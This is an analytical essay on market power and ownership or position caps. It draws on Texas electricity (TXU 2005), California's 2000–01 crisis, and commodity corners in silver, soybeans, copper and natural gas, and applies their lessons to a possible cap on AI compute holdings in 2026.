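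Five companies with 20% each form that kind of market. In the standard model, each company assumes that the others will not change their output, so f is zero and the markup is s/e. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the markup is 40%, four times that of a 20% supplier facing small and flexible rivals. A cap that leaves five equal holders may therefore leave them more power over prices than the formula implies.

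### When buyers cannot do without one supplier

Elasticities are hard to measure, so electricity regulators often use a simpler test. They check whether the market could meet demand if one supplier offered nothing. If it could not, that supplier is called pivotal.

Suppose a region's power plants can produce 100 units and the largest owner controls 20 of those units. When demand is 75, buyers can get everything they need from the other owners' 80 units. When demand is 85, at least five units must come from the largest owner, and it can set the price for them.

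An owner who charges a high price sells less but can still make more profit. If each unit costs $30 to produce and the competitive price is $50, selling all 20 units at that price makes a profit of $400. Selling only the five units that nobody else can supply makes more than that at any price above $110.

An owner is pivotal whenever its capacity exceeds the spare capacity in the whole market. To prevent this in a market with 100 units of capacity, a cap would have to be 15% when demand is 85 units and 5% when demand is 95. When demand reaches 100, every owner is pivotal, even one with a single small plant.

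Ordinary measures of concentration don't show whether demand can be met without a particular company. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. Five companies with 20% each score 2,000, whether demand is 75 or 85. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission therefore uses a form of the pivotal-supplier test as a first check before it lets a company sell power at market prices.

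A pivotal company has a reason to raise prices only if it can predict when buyers will need it and it sells more than it buys at the inflated price. A company that owns power plants but buys more power for its own customers than its plants produce would increase its own costs by raising prices.

The test can also miss the risk that two owners hold back supply at the same time. When demand is 75, no owner of 20 units is pivotal alone, but if two such owners hold back together, the others can supply only 60.

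### The 20% cap in Texas

Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity*, a generating company may not "own and control" more than 20% of the capacity located in a power region or able to deliver to it. The calculation includes plants that generate power for their owner's use and plants due to start within 12 months. A compute cap written the same way would count a company's private data centres and the chips it was still installing.

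The law also lets companies that came from the biggest former utilities leave out certain old plants in polluted areas, so such a company could comply while owning slightly more than 20%. In 2023, Geren's *H.B. No. 3054* proposed raising the cap to 25%, but the Texas Utilities Code still set it at 20% in 2026.

In 2005, Texas power companies arranged about 95% of their electricity in advance. The grid operator, ERCOT, bought the rest through an auction every 15 minutes. It accepted the cheapest offers first and paid every successful seller the highest price it accepted. A company could therefore raise the price of everything sold in the auction by asking a high price for the last few units.

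Potomac Economics, the state's independent market monitor, investigated how the Dallas company TXU behaved in these auctions between June and September 2005. Lloyd (2007) released the findings for the state's utility commission in *Investigation by the Independent Market Monitor of the Wholesale Market Activities*. The monitor counted 657 quarter-hours with price spikes, defined as prices above 20 times an index of natural gas prices. TXU was pivotal in about 554 of them, or 84%.

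At noon on 11 July, for example, ERCOT needed 3,138 megawatts. Companies other than TXU had offered about 2,940 megawatts, so roughly 200 had to come from TXU. TXU had offered nothing below $150 per megawatt-hour, and the price settled at $252.

Part of the reason was that much of the cheaper capacity could not supply power in time. Some plants could not increase their output fast enough, and others were behind congested power lines. Without those constraints, the price would have been $116. The 20% cap counts all the capacity on the grid, but buyers could use only what could reach them within 15 minutes.

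Congestion could also split the grid into smaller markets. TXU controlled about 40% of generation in North Texas and 45% in West Texas, according to Electricity Forum's *Bill aims to deter monopoly-like control*. The bill would have applied the 20% cap within each zone and let a company above the cap sell temporary control of some capacity instead of selling plants.

The monitor's clearest comparison is between TXU's offers in the northern zone at 5:30 p.m. on 19 and 20 July. On the 19th, TXU offered power at close to cost and sold 1,539 megawatts. On the 20th, it used mostly the same plants and gas was slightly cheaper, but it asked much more and sold only 185 megawatts, at $276 per megawatt-hour. The monitor calculated that offers at cost that day would have sold 1,074 megawatts at $78. On those sales alone, the high price was more profitable if producing a megawatt-hour cost TXU more than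 about $37, and the gas alone probably cost more than that.

To estimate the effect over the whole summer, the monitor replaced TXU's offers with its estimated costs and reran the auctions on a copy of ERCOT's software. It found that TXU had raised the average price by 15.5%, and by 26% in August. Buyers had paid about $70 million extra, and TXU had gained about $19.6 million.

TXU called its approach the "Rational Bidding Strategy" and said its offers reflected the full cost of owning and running its plants, including the original investment. The monitor replied that money already spent should not affect a competitive company's offers, because a running plant earns something at any price above its fuel and other running costs. If each of TXU's plants had belonged to a different company, any owner asking hundreds of dollars above cost would have lost the sale to a cheaper rival. On this argument,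 prices were high because one company owned so many plants, which supports a tighter cap.

TXU had also arranged enough power in advance to be a net seller in the auctions in almost every daytime hour that the monitor studied. The utility commission's Market Oversight Division (MOD) had earlier noted that TXU bought more electricity than it sold overall, because it had so many household and business customers, which might suggest that high prices would hurt it. A company's total purchases and sales can therefore be misleading about whether it would profit from a high price at a particular moment.

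TXU "vigorously" denied any wrongdoing, according to Electricity Forum's *PUC staff recalculates penalty in alleged market manipulation*. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2009) records that the monitor found an error in ERCOT's data and cut its estimate of the harm to $57 million. Commission staff reduced the penalty they were seeking from $210 million to $171 million. In December 2008, more than three years after the events, the company settled for $15 million.

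Because TXU settled, no judge or commissioner ruled on the monitor's evidence. If the correction reduced the estimated profit in proportion to the estimated harm, TXU paid roughly what it had gained. A penalty of that size is too small to deter a company with any chance of escaping punishment.

The cap did not stop a company from raising prices for a whole summer, but it may still have done some good. TXU had sold some of its plants, and without a limit it might have been pivotal on many more days. The monitor thought the Texas market overall had generally been competitive.

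Texas responded by regulating conduct rather than lowering the cap. *Scope of Competition in Electric Markets in Texas* (2007), a report by the Public Utility Commission of Texas, describes 2006 rules that listed withholding production as an abuse of market power. The rules exempted companies with less than 5% of capacity from claims that they had market power over the whole grid. The commission also planned to raise the maximum offer in the auctions from $1,000 to $3,000 per megawatt-hour by 2009, because investors would not build plants for peak hours unless prices could rise when power was truly scarce. A regulator of compute would face the same difficulty, since the high rental prices that hurt buyers in a shortage also pay for new chips.

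### California's smaller suppliers

In Texas, the company that raised prices was close to the cap. In California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, a 20% cap would not have restricted the main private generators, because each owned less than a tenth of the state's capacity.

In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) compared prices from June 1998 to October 2000 with estimates of competitive prices. They estimated the running cost of each gas-fired plant and worked out which plants would have been needed to meet demand in each hour. In a competitive market, the running cost of the most expensive plant needed would set the price. They could then divide the state's electricity bill into production costs, the ordinary profits of cheaper plants, and the extra payments caused by market power.

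California's spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Higher production costs explained 21% of the increase, and ordinary competitive profits another 20%. Borenstein and colleagues attributed the remaining 59%, or about $4.1 billion, to market power.

In the first two years, prices had been close to competitive levels in low-demand months and well above them in the summers. Ownership does not change with the seasons, so the same companies must have had far more power over the price in summer than in spring. *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000), an earlier study by the same economists, had found that market power added about 16% to the cost of electricity overall, and called that a lower bound.

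The economists Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn used a similar method for the summer of 2000, allowing for gas prices, imports and the cost of pollution permits, and also found prices well above competitive levels. They then examined output in the most expensive hours and found that some power companies had left capacity idle that they could have run at a profit. Idle capacity is more direct evidence of withholding than a high price, though a plant may be idle because it has broken down or reached its emissions limit.

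A more general objection is that these calculations understate what production would cost under competition. Real plants take hours to start and cannot change output instantly, so even a perfectly competitive market will sometimes run an expensive plant while a cheaper one is still warming up. Mansur tested this on the market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland in *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets*. The usual method put production costs 13–21% above competitive levels, which he argues overstated the real waste.

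Mansur's criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 59%, but a weaker reason to doubt that the generators had market power, which he accepts was a result of opening these markets to competition. Even if half of what Borenstein and colleagues counted as market power was the cost of starting and stopping plants, about $2 billion would remain. The criticism is also weaker against the Texas study, because ERCOT's software accounted for congestion and for how quickly plants could increase output.

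### How tight the compute market was in 2026

Epoch AI described compute supply as tight in May 2026, when rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, the data centre built by xAI, suggests that large buyers were willing to pay even more. The deal is worth up to $15 billion a year and covers Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, the rate would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than double the 2024 rental price of an H100. The real rate is lower because the deal includes the second site and $15 billion is the maximum, but Epoch AI thought that Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

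Anthropic could afford a 10% rise in compute rents. Its revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $30 billion three months later, while its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. A company whose sales are growing that fast will not cut its use of compute much in response. Developers with less money, or with work that can wait, might cut back much more.

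These prices are much less reliable than those from an electricity auction. Kutler (2026), in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, quotes Ty Greenberg, a co-founder of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, who points out that compute has no single observable price and that nobody has to report deals. Prices vary with the chip, region, provider and contract length. Nobody can yet estimate e or f for compute as economists have for electricity.

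The supply of AI compute tripled in 2025, which is growth of about 10% a month. At that rate, if demand stayed the same and a holder withheld 5% of the world's supply, new chips would replace the withheld compute in just over two weeks, whereas replacing 5% of a power grid takes years.

But demand was growing too, and a fast-growing supply does not necessarily respond quickly to price. Customers ordered next month's chips long ago, and a memory shortage had limited how many chips suppliers could add. The quickest response to a higher price is to install chips that have already left the factory. Epoch AI's reference estimate implies that, at the end of 2025, companies had sold about 4 million H100-equivalents that were not yet running. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks.

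Over several years, money may come to limit the supply of compute. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI infrastructure to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It calculated that once the leading developers have taken up most of the available compute, they could keep quadrupling their supply only if that spending more than doubled every year. So the elasticity of supply is probably low over a month, higher over a year, and uncertain after that.

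The pivotal-supplier test, which treats an owner as pivotal if demand can't be met without its chips, suggests that even small owners had some power over prices. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so Google was pivotal if customers and owners together needed more than the other 12 million. If all 16 million were busy, every owner was pivotal. However, the test assumes that demand must be met at once, as it must on a power grid to avoid a blackout. Many users of compute can postpone a training run or use a smaller model, which weakens a pivotal owner's power over prices.

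A company that holds much of one type of chip has more power to set its price when customers' software runs well only on that type, because they can't easily switch. Owners of local power plants gain similar power when a congested line limits the electricity coming in from elsewhere. A 20% cap on all compute would not directly limit a company's share of one type of chip.

### Whether owners would gain by withholding chips

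High rents alone cannot show that an owner is withholding chips. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's electricity costs about 9 cents, so about 95% of a $2 hourly rent is markup over running costs. The markup would be this high even if hundreds of owners were competing, because most of the rent pays for the chip itself and buyers bid up rents when all chips are in use. A regulator would have to ask, as the Texas monitor did, whether rents would fall if the owner offered more capacity.

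An owner that also uses chips can withhold them from the rental market at much less cost than a power company can withhold electricity, because it can use the chips itself. Suppose owners rent out 60 units of compute at $2 an hour each, and one company supplies ten of them. The elasticity of demand is 0.2, and nobody can add capacity this month. If the company withdraws one unit, supply falls by 1.7% and the price rises by about 8%, or 17 cents. The company earns an extra $1.50 an hour on its other nine units but loses $2 in rent, so leaving the tenth unit idle costs it 50 cents an hour. The company profits if it can use that unit itself for work worth more than 50 cents an hour, even though a customer would have paid $2.

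Long contracts make withdrawing a unit less profitable at first. Suppose 48 of the 60 units are on fixed-price contracts, including eight of the company's ten, which leaves 12 available at the current price. Withdrawing one raises the price by about 42%, or 83 cents, but the company has only one other unit to rent at the higher price. Its own use of the withdrawn unit now has to be worth more than $1.17 for the withdrawal to be profitable. The incentive grows again if customers expect high prices to last and accept them when they renew their contracts. The Texas monitor expected high auction prices to raise the price of later contracts in the same way.

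Withholding of this kind would be hard to prove. A power company with an idle plant has to explain why it was not running, but a cloud company can say, perhaps truthfully, that it needed the chips to train a model. Epoch AI's account of the market in 2026 does not show any owner withholding chips to raise rents.

In the Colossus 1 deal, by contrast, xAI rented out a site built for its own models. This added nearly 2% of the world's operating compute, as estimated for the end of 2025, to the rental market without requiring any new chips. Leading developers probably used less than half of the world's compute at that time, so a good deal more could follow if rents rose above the value owners placed on their own uses.

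Whether an owner would want higher rents depends on how much compute it rents out. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to companies and also serves them Google's own models, so Google could gain from higher rents. Meta owned about 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 but used most of it for its own services. Late that year it began signing large deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. As long as Meta rents more compute from others than it rents out, higher rents will cost it money. Yet a cap that counts only the chips a company owns would restrict Meta before it restricted a smaller cloud company that rents out its whole fleet.

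## What happened to corners in markets that had position limits

Commodity exchanges were limiting futures positions long before Texas capped ownership of power plants to try to prevent dominance. In four modern cases (silver in 1979–80, soybeans in 1989, copper in 1995–96 and natural gas in 2006), large traders got around the limits or operated without them. None of these traders built their position under a fixed limit that applied to them, so the cases show more about gaps in limits than about how well a binding limit works.

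### Silver, 1979–80

In the summer of 1979 the Texas oil heirs Bunker and Herbert Hunt began adding to their already large silver holdings. They and a company they ran with two Saudi investors held 123 million ounces at the end of July and 195 million at the start of 1980, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. About half was in futures. Their futures made up only 9% of open interest on the two main US exchanges, but were for an amount of silver equal to 76% of the certified metal in the exchanges' warehouses.

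The March 1980 silver contract was even tighter. At the end of December 1979, the Hunts and another group of traders owned more than half the silver in the depositories of COMEX, the New York metals exchange. They also held March futures equal to 122% of all the silver there, Berkovitz told the CFTC in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (2010). If the modern limit of 25% of deliverable supply had applied to each group, the two together could have claimed at most half of that supply.

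Silver had no position limit when the Hunts started buying it. Congress had urged the new CFTC in 1974 to regulate silver futures, but neither the agency nor the exchanges had set a limit for any metal. In October 1979, CFTC staff warned that the Hunts might own half the silver traded on the big exchanges. The commissioners were divided and did nothing, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009).

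The exchanges acted first, starting with the Chicago Board of Trade, which imposed an emergency limit of 600 silver contracts in October 1979. COMEX followed on 7 January 1980 with limits of 500 contracts for the nearest months and 2,000 for all months together. Each contract covered 5,000 ounces, so the COMEX limit for all months was 10 million ounces. The Hunts and their company held futures on about 100 million ounces across the two exchanges.

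Silver rose from less than $10 an ounce before August to $34.45 at the end of December. It kept rising after COMEX announced its limit, from $38.75 on 11 January to $48.70 on 17 January, and briefly passed $50 that day. On 21 January COMEX restricted trading to liquidation, so traders could close existing positions but open new ones only as hedges. The next day the price fell by about $10, to $34.

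The timing suggests that the ban on new speculative buying did more than the limit to break the price. The exchanges' sharp increase in margins, the deposits traders must put down on each contract, also contributed. So did high prices, which had cut industrial demand and persuaded people to sell old coins and family silver. Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges in The New American (1986), arguing that high margins shut out small buyers while the limits forced large holders to sell. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*, a report on the CFTC's 1985 complaint against the brothers, also credited the January limits with ending the boom. Neither account separates the effect of the limit from that of the ban two weeks later.

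The Hunts could also reduce their futures without reducing their silver. In mid-January they agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces of metal from the dealer Philipp Brothers at about $36 an ounce, and gave it 5,698 futures contracts in exchange. The dealer had proposed the deal to escape margin payments on its own futures, so this was not simply a way to get under the limit. But it cut the Hunts' futures by more than a quarter and left them with just as much silver. A limit on compute futures would have the same gap if a trader could exchange contracts for a lease on a data centre.

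The price of silver stayed between $31 and $38.50 for about six weeks, then fell from $29.75 on 10 March to $10.80 on 27 March. By then the Hunts had run out of cash. Their silver-related borrowing had grown from $522 million in mid-January to about $1.4 billion, mostly to cover margin payments and deliveries. Their default threatened several of the country's largest brokers, and they needed a $1.1 billion loan to refinance their debts.

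SEC staff recommended limiting how much a broker could have at risk with any one customer. The January limits had made such exposure more dangerous, because a trader already far above a new limit has to sell, and a forced sale of that size can bankrupt the trader's lenders.

The CFTC justified its 1981 requirement that exchanges set position limits by saying that limits on the Hunts' futures might have prevented the crisis. An early limit would have made it harder for the Hunts to build such a large position on borrowed money, but it would not have stopped them from buying bullion, which was the other half of their holding and the closest to a lasting concentration.

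### Soybeans, 1989

A fixed limit barred speculators from holding more than 3 million bushels of soybean futures. Ferruzzi, an Italian conglomerate that had become the third-largest soybean processor in the United States, held almost seven times that amount with official permission. It had a hedge exemption because it processed and exported beans.

Ferruzzi held about 20 million bushels of May soybean futures at the start of May, took delivery on much of the position and sold the rest. It then built an equally large position in the July contract. Pirrong reports in *Detecting Manipulation in Futures Markets* that the July position was about 35% of open interest by 30 June, and that Ferruzzi also owned about 85% of the deliverable stocks. Anyone who had sold July futures would have to bring soybeans to Chicago from farther away or buy contracts back from Ferruzzi.

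Regulators noticed early and spent weeks asking Ferruzzi to reduce its position. They revoked its exemption for May on the last day of trading, too late to make much difference. Between 25 May and 11 July, the CFTC asked Ferruzzi at least ten more times to reduce its position voluntarily, and the Chicago Board of Trade asked at least six times, according to *Chicago Futures Market* (1990), an inquiry by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Ferruzzi refused in a letter that reached the exchange on 10 July.

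The next day the CFTC told Ferruzzi that it would no longer treat futures held against expected processing needs as hedges in the last three days of trading. The exchange also issued an emergency order requiring every trader with more than 3 million bushels of July futures to cut the position by at least 20% each trading day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bid to Corner Soybean Market Spurs Action*. Those traders could hold no more than 1 million bushels when the contract expired on 20 July. Soybean futures fell 5% in a day, to $6.86 a bushel, according to Time's *Ferruzzi's Big Pot of Beans*.

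A falling price does not prove that Ferruzzi had been squeezing the market, especially as rain was easing fears of another drought. Pirrong therefore compared the expiring contract's price with prices that a squeeze in Chicago should affect less: September and November futures, beans sold in central Illinois, and the oil and meal that processors get from a bushel. Using data from 1982 to 1995, he estimated how the expiring contract's price normally moved with these other prices, then looked for movements that those prices could not explain.

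Between 2 and 8 May 1989, the May contract rose 2.8% more than predicted from the other prices. No other five-day period in Pirrong's sample of May contracts had a rise nearly as large. In July, the expiring contract fell 1.8% more than predicted on the day after the emergency order. It gained 3.2% over two days when traders feared that Ferruzzi would defy the exchange, then fell 6.4% more than predicted on 20 July, after the company had sold almost its entire position. Pirrong concluded that the July price had been at least 5% too high. A drought scare would have raised bean prices in central Illinois too, and would not easily explain why the Chicago price followed news about one company.

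Ferruzzi's purchases also made little sense for a company that only needed soybeans. On 8 May, the futures price was 16 cents a bushel below the price at the Gulf of Mexico, where most exporters load their ships. But shipping Chicago beans there and bringing them up to export quality cost about 36.5 cents a bushel, which made them 20.5 cents more expensive than beans already at the Gulf. Ferruzzi shipped Chicago beans to the Gulf anyway. Meanwhile, other merchants sent barges up the Illinois River to deliver beans in Chicago, where workers unloaded them into warehouses and loaded beans onto other barges going back down the river.

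Pirrong chose which weeks to test after the accusations were public, so his very small probabilities are somewhat less impressive than they look. But the prices, shipments and purchases all fit a squeeze, and he tested the main rival explanation. This is strong evidence that Ferruzzi exercised market power in both months. The company denied wrongdoing but accepted the largest fine in the exchange's history and paid $21.5 million to settle a class action.

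Emergency action worked better in July than Pirrong's general criticism of it suggests. He found that shipments were less distorted in July than in May, even though prices were more distorted. He thought the most likely reason was the forced sale, which meant sellers no longer needed to haul as many extra beans to Chicago. But the July contract had already been overpriced for about six weeks, and hedgers who bought back their contracts during that time were not protected.

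But farmers sued the exchange for more than $100 million, alleging that the order had lowered soybean prices by 20% to benefit powerful traders, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. The 20% figure is much larger than the premium Pirrong estimated, and some of the fall must have come from better weather. A federal court later ruled for the exchange, which called the ruling a vindication in a statement published by Mondo Visione.

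### Copper, 1995–96

Yasuo Hamanaka, chief copper trader at the Japanese trading house Sumitomo, dealt mainly on the London Metal Exchange (LME), which had no fixed position limits like those in the United States. The U.S. exchange COMEX limited copper positions in the delivery month to 2,500 contracts, or about 28,000 tonnes. By the autumn of 1995, Hamanaka and an associated firm had reportedly bought futures on nearly 2 million tonnes, along with about half of the LME's copper warrants, which are certificates of ownership for metal in its warehouses.

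Traders called Hamanaka "Mr Five Percent" because of his supposed share of the world copper market, but as with silver, the share of deliverable metal mattered more. In a complaint against Hamanaka's associates, the CFTC (1999) alleged that they had acquired a controlling position in the LME's warehouse stocks and kept most or all of that copper off the market. Buyers of copper for immediate delivery then paid more, even though mines and factories still had plenty.

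Copper rose above $3,000 a tonne in August 1995, then drifted down. It fell sharply on 6 June 1996, the day after Hamanaka confessed to irregular trading. It then traded at roughly $2,000–2,300 a tonne, judging from the per-pound prices in The Northern Miner's *Collapse of copper price wreaks havoc on LME*. Prices dropped again on 14 June, when Sumitomo announced that it had dismissed him.

Surveillance did not quickly end Sumitomo's copper scheme. The CFTC (1996) said it had watched copper more closely since 1995 and had been investigating for more than seven months, with help from British regulators and the LME. According to The Northern Miner, Sumitomo discovered the trades because an offshore bank sent it vouchers that did not match its own books. The investigation may have put pressure on the company, but no authority had forced it to reduce its position before that discovery.

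In 1998 the CFTC found that Sumitomo had manipulated the market and imposed a $150 million penalty in a settlement in which the company neither admitted nor denied the findings (CFTC, 1998). Sumitomo also agreed to pay British regulators $8 million (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The company said its trader had acted without permission, but the CFTC order made no finding on that claim.

Of these cases, copper comes closest to testing surveillance without position limits, an approach an advisory committee had recommended to the CFTC in 1976. The result is discouraging, but the test is far from perfect, because a US regulator was watching a market in London, where it could not order a trader to sell. A limit on the LME might also have failed if it exempted hedgers, because Hamanaka had arranged circular sales with a Zambian copper producer to make his futures look like hedges.

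The COMEX limit did not protect COMEX's own users either, because copper prices in New York follow those in London. Anyone buying copper at the New York price paid for the distortion. A country that limited compute holdings at home could likewise face high rents if someone cornered the supply abroad.

### Natural gas, 2006

According to *Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2007), Amaranth, a Connecticut hedge fund, held up to 100,000 natural gas contracts for delivery in a single month. These contracts covered an amount equal to about 5% of the gas the United States used in a year, or 60% of an average month's use. At times in the summer of 2006, the fund also held about 40% of all outstanding contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) for the coming winter.

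For contracts that were not close to expiry, NYMEX had an accountability level of 12,000 contracts in one month instead of a fixed limit. In August it told Amaranth to reduce its positions in the next contracts to expire. Amaranth did so, but it bought more on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), where neither limits nor accountability levels applied, and its combined position in September and October gas grew.

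The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined millions of trades and concluded that Amaranth had dominated the natural gas market and distorted prices (*Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market*, 2007). It wanted Congress to close the "Enron loophole", which had left electronic energy markets such as ICE largely outside the CFTC's control (*Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coleman Report On Excessive Speculation*).

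ICE's defenders objected that its contracts did not need position limits because they were cash-settled, and noted that NYMEX had a nearly identical contract without them. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between the exchanges. But cash settlement does not remove the incentive to push up the settlement price, so positions on ICE may still have been harmful.

Amaranth did not carry out a classic corner. It built most of its position long before anyone could demand delivery of winter gas, and its size did not give it lasting control over the price. The fund collapsed in September 2006 after prices moved against it and it lost $6.4 billion. The case is more useful as evidence about enforcement, because Amaranth faced a restriction on one exchange and none on the other, and its overall position grew even though it obeyed the restriction.

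### Which rules stopped the traders

| Market | Largest reported position | Rule while the trader was buying | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | Futures on about 100 million ounces, plus a similar amount of metal | None at first; limits from October 1979 in Chicago and January 1980 in New York | Ban on new speculative trades, then default |
| Soybeans | More than 20 million bushels of futures and about 85% of deliverable stocks | Limit of 3 million bushels, but with a hedge exemption | Loss of the exemption and an order to sell |
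| Copper | Futures on nearly 2 million tonnes and about half of LME warrants | No fixed limit in London | Discovery by the trader's employer |
| Natural gas | Up to 100,000 contracts in one month | Accountability level on NYMEX, nothing on ICE | Trading losses |

Regulators or exchanges knew about all four positions before they collapsed, but knowing about them was not enough. CFTC staff saw the danger in silver three months before the price peaked, and officials pleaded with Ferruzzi for more than six weeks. The silver and soybean positions came down only after exchanges used their emergency powers and, in the soybean case, the CFTC also withdrew an exemption.

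In soybeans, the CFTC's decision about the exemption may have been enough on its own. A CFTC official told the GAO that the decision would have forced Ferruzzi to sell much of its position even if the exchange had done nothing that day. If the CFTC had made the same decision in early May, it might have prevented both squeezes, but officials would have had to overrule a real soybean processor about its own needs before they had the price evidence that later made Pirrong confident.

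The fixed limit still mattered, even though Ferruzzi had permission to exceed it, because withdrawing an exemption has no effect unless a limit then applies. The limit allowed the CFTC to act without proving manipulation and gave the exchange a figure to use in its order. I would not expect discretionary supervision to work as well without a fixed limit. Amaranth shows why the limit needs to cover every market where the trader can buy.

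Emergency powers are harder to judge because they are broad. The CFTC can direct an exchange to act if it finds an emergency, such as a threatened corner. An exchange's board has even more freedom. In Chicago, two-thirds of the directors voting could declare an emergency and order traders to sell. The CFTC and the exchange both told the GAO that they used these powers only as a last resort, which helps explain why they acted so late.

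People who use emergency powers may also profit from them. Some governors of the silver exchanges, or their employers, had bet on lower prices and faced large margin payments when they voted to restrict trading. According to the SEC, a CFTC review found no evidence that would prove a conflict of interest. In the soybean case, directors with their own positions in the July contract did not take part. The GAO found that also excluding directors whose firms or customers had such positions would not have changed the result of the vote. But an exchange official warned that a stricter rule could leave too few directors to hold a meeting. A board with emergency powers over compute would have the same problem if its experts came from cloud companies and AI developers.

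### Studies of larger numbers of corners

Four famous cases cannot show how often limits work, because a corner that never started would not have become famous. Studies of many corners are more useful, but few exist, and none compares markets that had strict limits with markets that had loose ones.

In *The Effect of Futures Markets and Corners on Storage*, the economist Netz used historical accounts to identify 38 corners or attempted corners in Chicago between 1865 and 1888, decades before the first federal position limits. She tested whether wheat prices were unusual in the last two weeks of the month of each corner and the first two weeks of the next month. Only seven of the 38 had a statistically significant effect on the price of wheat for immediate sale, and seven had a significant effect on the amount in storage.

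Many corners therefore seem to have failed without a regulator intervening. Netz explains that other speculators buy alongside a suspected cornerer, which makes the position more expensive to build, while sellers bring in extra grain. Her test could have missed some real squeezes, because it used fixed two-week periods and a squeeze might last only a few days. Even so, her results give reason not to credit limits with preventing every corner that someone might have attempted.

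Allen, Litov and Mei (2006) documented several corners in company shares, according to Pirrong. In their model, people still sell in a market where a corner is possible because traders with bad news about a company make enough from selling its shares to cover occasional losses to a cornerer. The study helps to explain how corners arise, but it cannot show whether position limits on futures prevent them, because those limits do not apply to shares.

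Pirrong's list of modern squeezes includes US Treasury bond futures in 1986, two-year Treasury notes in 1991, British government bond futures in the 1990s and Brent crude oil at various times. Corners therefore did not disappear after the CFTC's 1981 rule. But several of these squeezes took place outside the US futures exchanges, and the list cannot include any squeezes that limits prevented.

### Corners that never happened

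We can't tell whether a position limit deterred corners by counting the ones that happened. Suppose traders would attempt 20 corners in a decade without a limit, and a limit deters 16 of them. The historical record will contain four corners. It will also contain four if the limit deters no one and traders attempt only four anyway.

Comparing the years before and after a limit is also a weak test of its effect, because authorities often tighten limits after a crisis. COMEX adopted its silver limit when prices were near their peak, and the CFTC's 1981 rule followed the crash. Markets usually calm down after such an extreme event, with or without new rules. Traders may also have become more cautious after watching the Hunts lose a fortune.

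Tight supply can also make limits look harmful. According to Berkovitz's history, COMEX reduced its copper limit from 2,500 contracts to 1,200 for most of the delivery month in 1988, after demand for copper had exceeded supply for several years. The exchange restored the higher limit in 1993. A simple comparison of those periods might show more squeezes under the stricter limit, because COMEX had imposed it when squeezes were most likely.

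A better study would follow the same commodity on two exchanges, before and after one of them changed its limit. A mine strike or poor harvest would affect both, so a change in the difference between them would be better evidence of the limit's effect. Researchers could apply Pirrong's price test to every expiring contract, not just those that had already attracted accusations. They would also need each trader's combined position on both exchanges. Otherwise, if a trader moved its position to the other exchange, as Amaranth did, they might conclude that the limit had worked.

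Confidential position records could reveal some of the deterrence that price records miss. If a limit restrains traders who would otherwise squeeze the market, many should hold positions just below it when supply is tight. When the exchange raises the limit, some should buy more, and squeezes should become more common. If traders buy more but squeezes do not increase, the limit was mainly restricting harmless speculation. Records of hedge exemptions would allow a similar comparison between firms that barely qualified to exceed the limit and firms that barely failed to qualify.

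## Who counts as one holder

The effect of a cap, and the results of any study of whether caps work, depend on whose holdings the regulator adds together. A 20% cap does little if a company can hold 19% in its own name and another 19% through a subsidiary.

Under US futures law, two traders count as one if either controls the other's trading, directly or indirectly, or if they trade under an express or implied agreement. The CFTC's current rules also normally require anyone who owns 10% or more of a trading firm to count the firm's entire position as their own, unless the two make their trading decisions independently.

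### The Hunts' soybeans, 1977

By August 1976, the brothers Bunker and Herbert Hunt each held 3 million bushels of soybean futures, the limit for a single speculator. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Hunt*, a 1979 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, describes what they did next.

On 25 February 1977, with both brothers at the limit, Bunker ordered 750,000 bushels in the name of his son Houston. A week later he ordered another 750,000, split equally among accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children did not have enough money in their bank accounts, so he lent them what they needed without interest. Herbert and his wife transferred their interests in a company, Hunt Holdings, to their three sons. Within a week one of the sons, Douglas, was buying soybeans for himself and the company, partly with his father's money.

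By 14 April the family held about 23.7 million bushels for delivery in May, July and August. The CFTC's complaint named eight defendants (seven Hunts and a company), and eight unrelated traders could lawfully have held 24 million bushels in total.

There was strong evidence that the Hunt brothers were acting together. Over six weeks, each made eight trades on the same days, through the same broker, in almost identical amounts and prices. An employee of the family's energy company prepared reports that combined their positions and profits, and later added the trades of Bunker's children. The Hunts argued that nobody had shown they meant to break the limit or move prices. The judges replied that intent did not matter, because a group breaks the law simply by holding too much. That made the case far easier to prove than the manipulation cases of the 1980s.

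The remedy came too late to affect the market. The CFTC sued on 28 April and published the family's positions, but the Hunts kept the disputed contracts until they expired. In September the trial judge found a violation but refused to ban future ones or to make the family give up its profits. The appeals court ruled in 1979 that he should have granted the ban. It also held that courts could take the profits, but sent that question back to him because it was hard to separate the gains on contracts above the limit from the rest, and nobody had said who should receive the money. A regulator enforcing a compute cap would need the power to order a reduction during the case.

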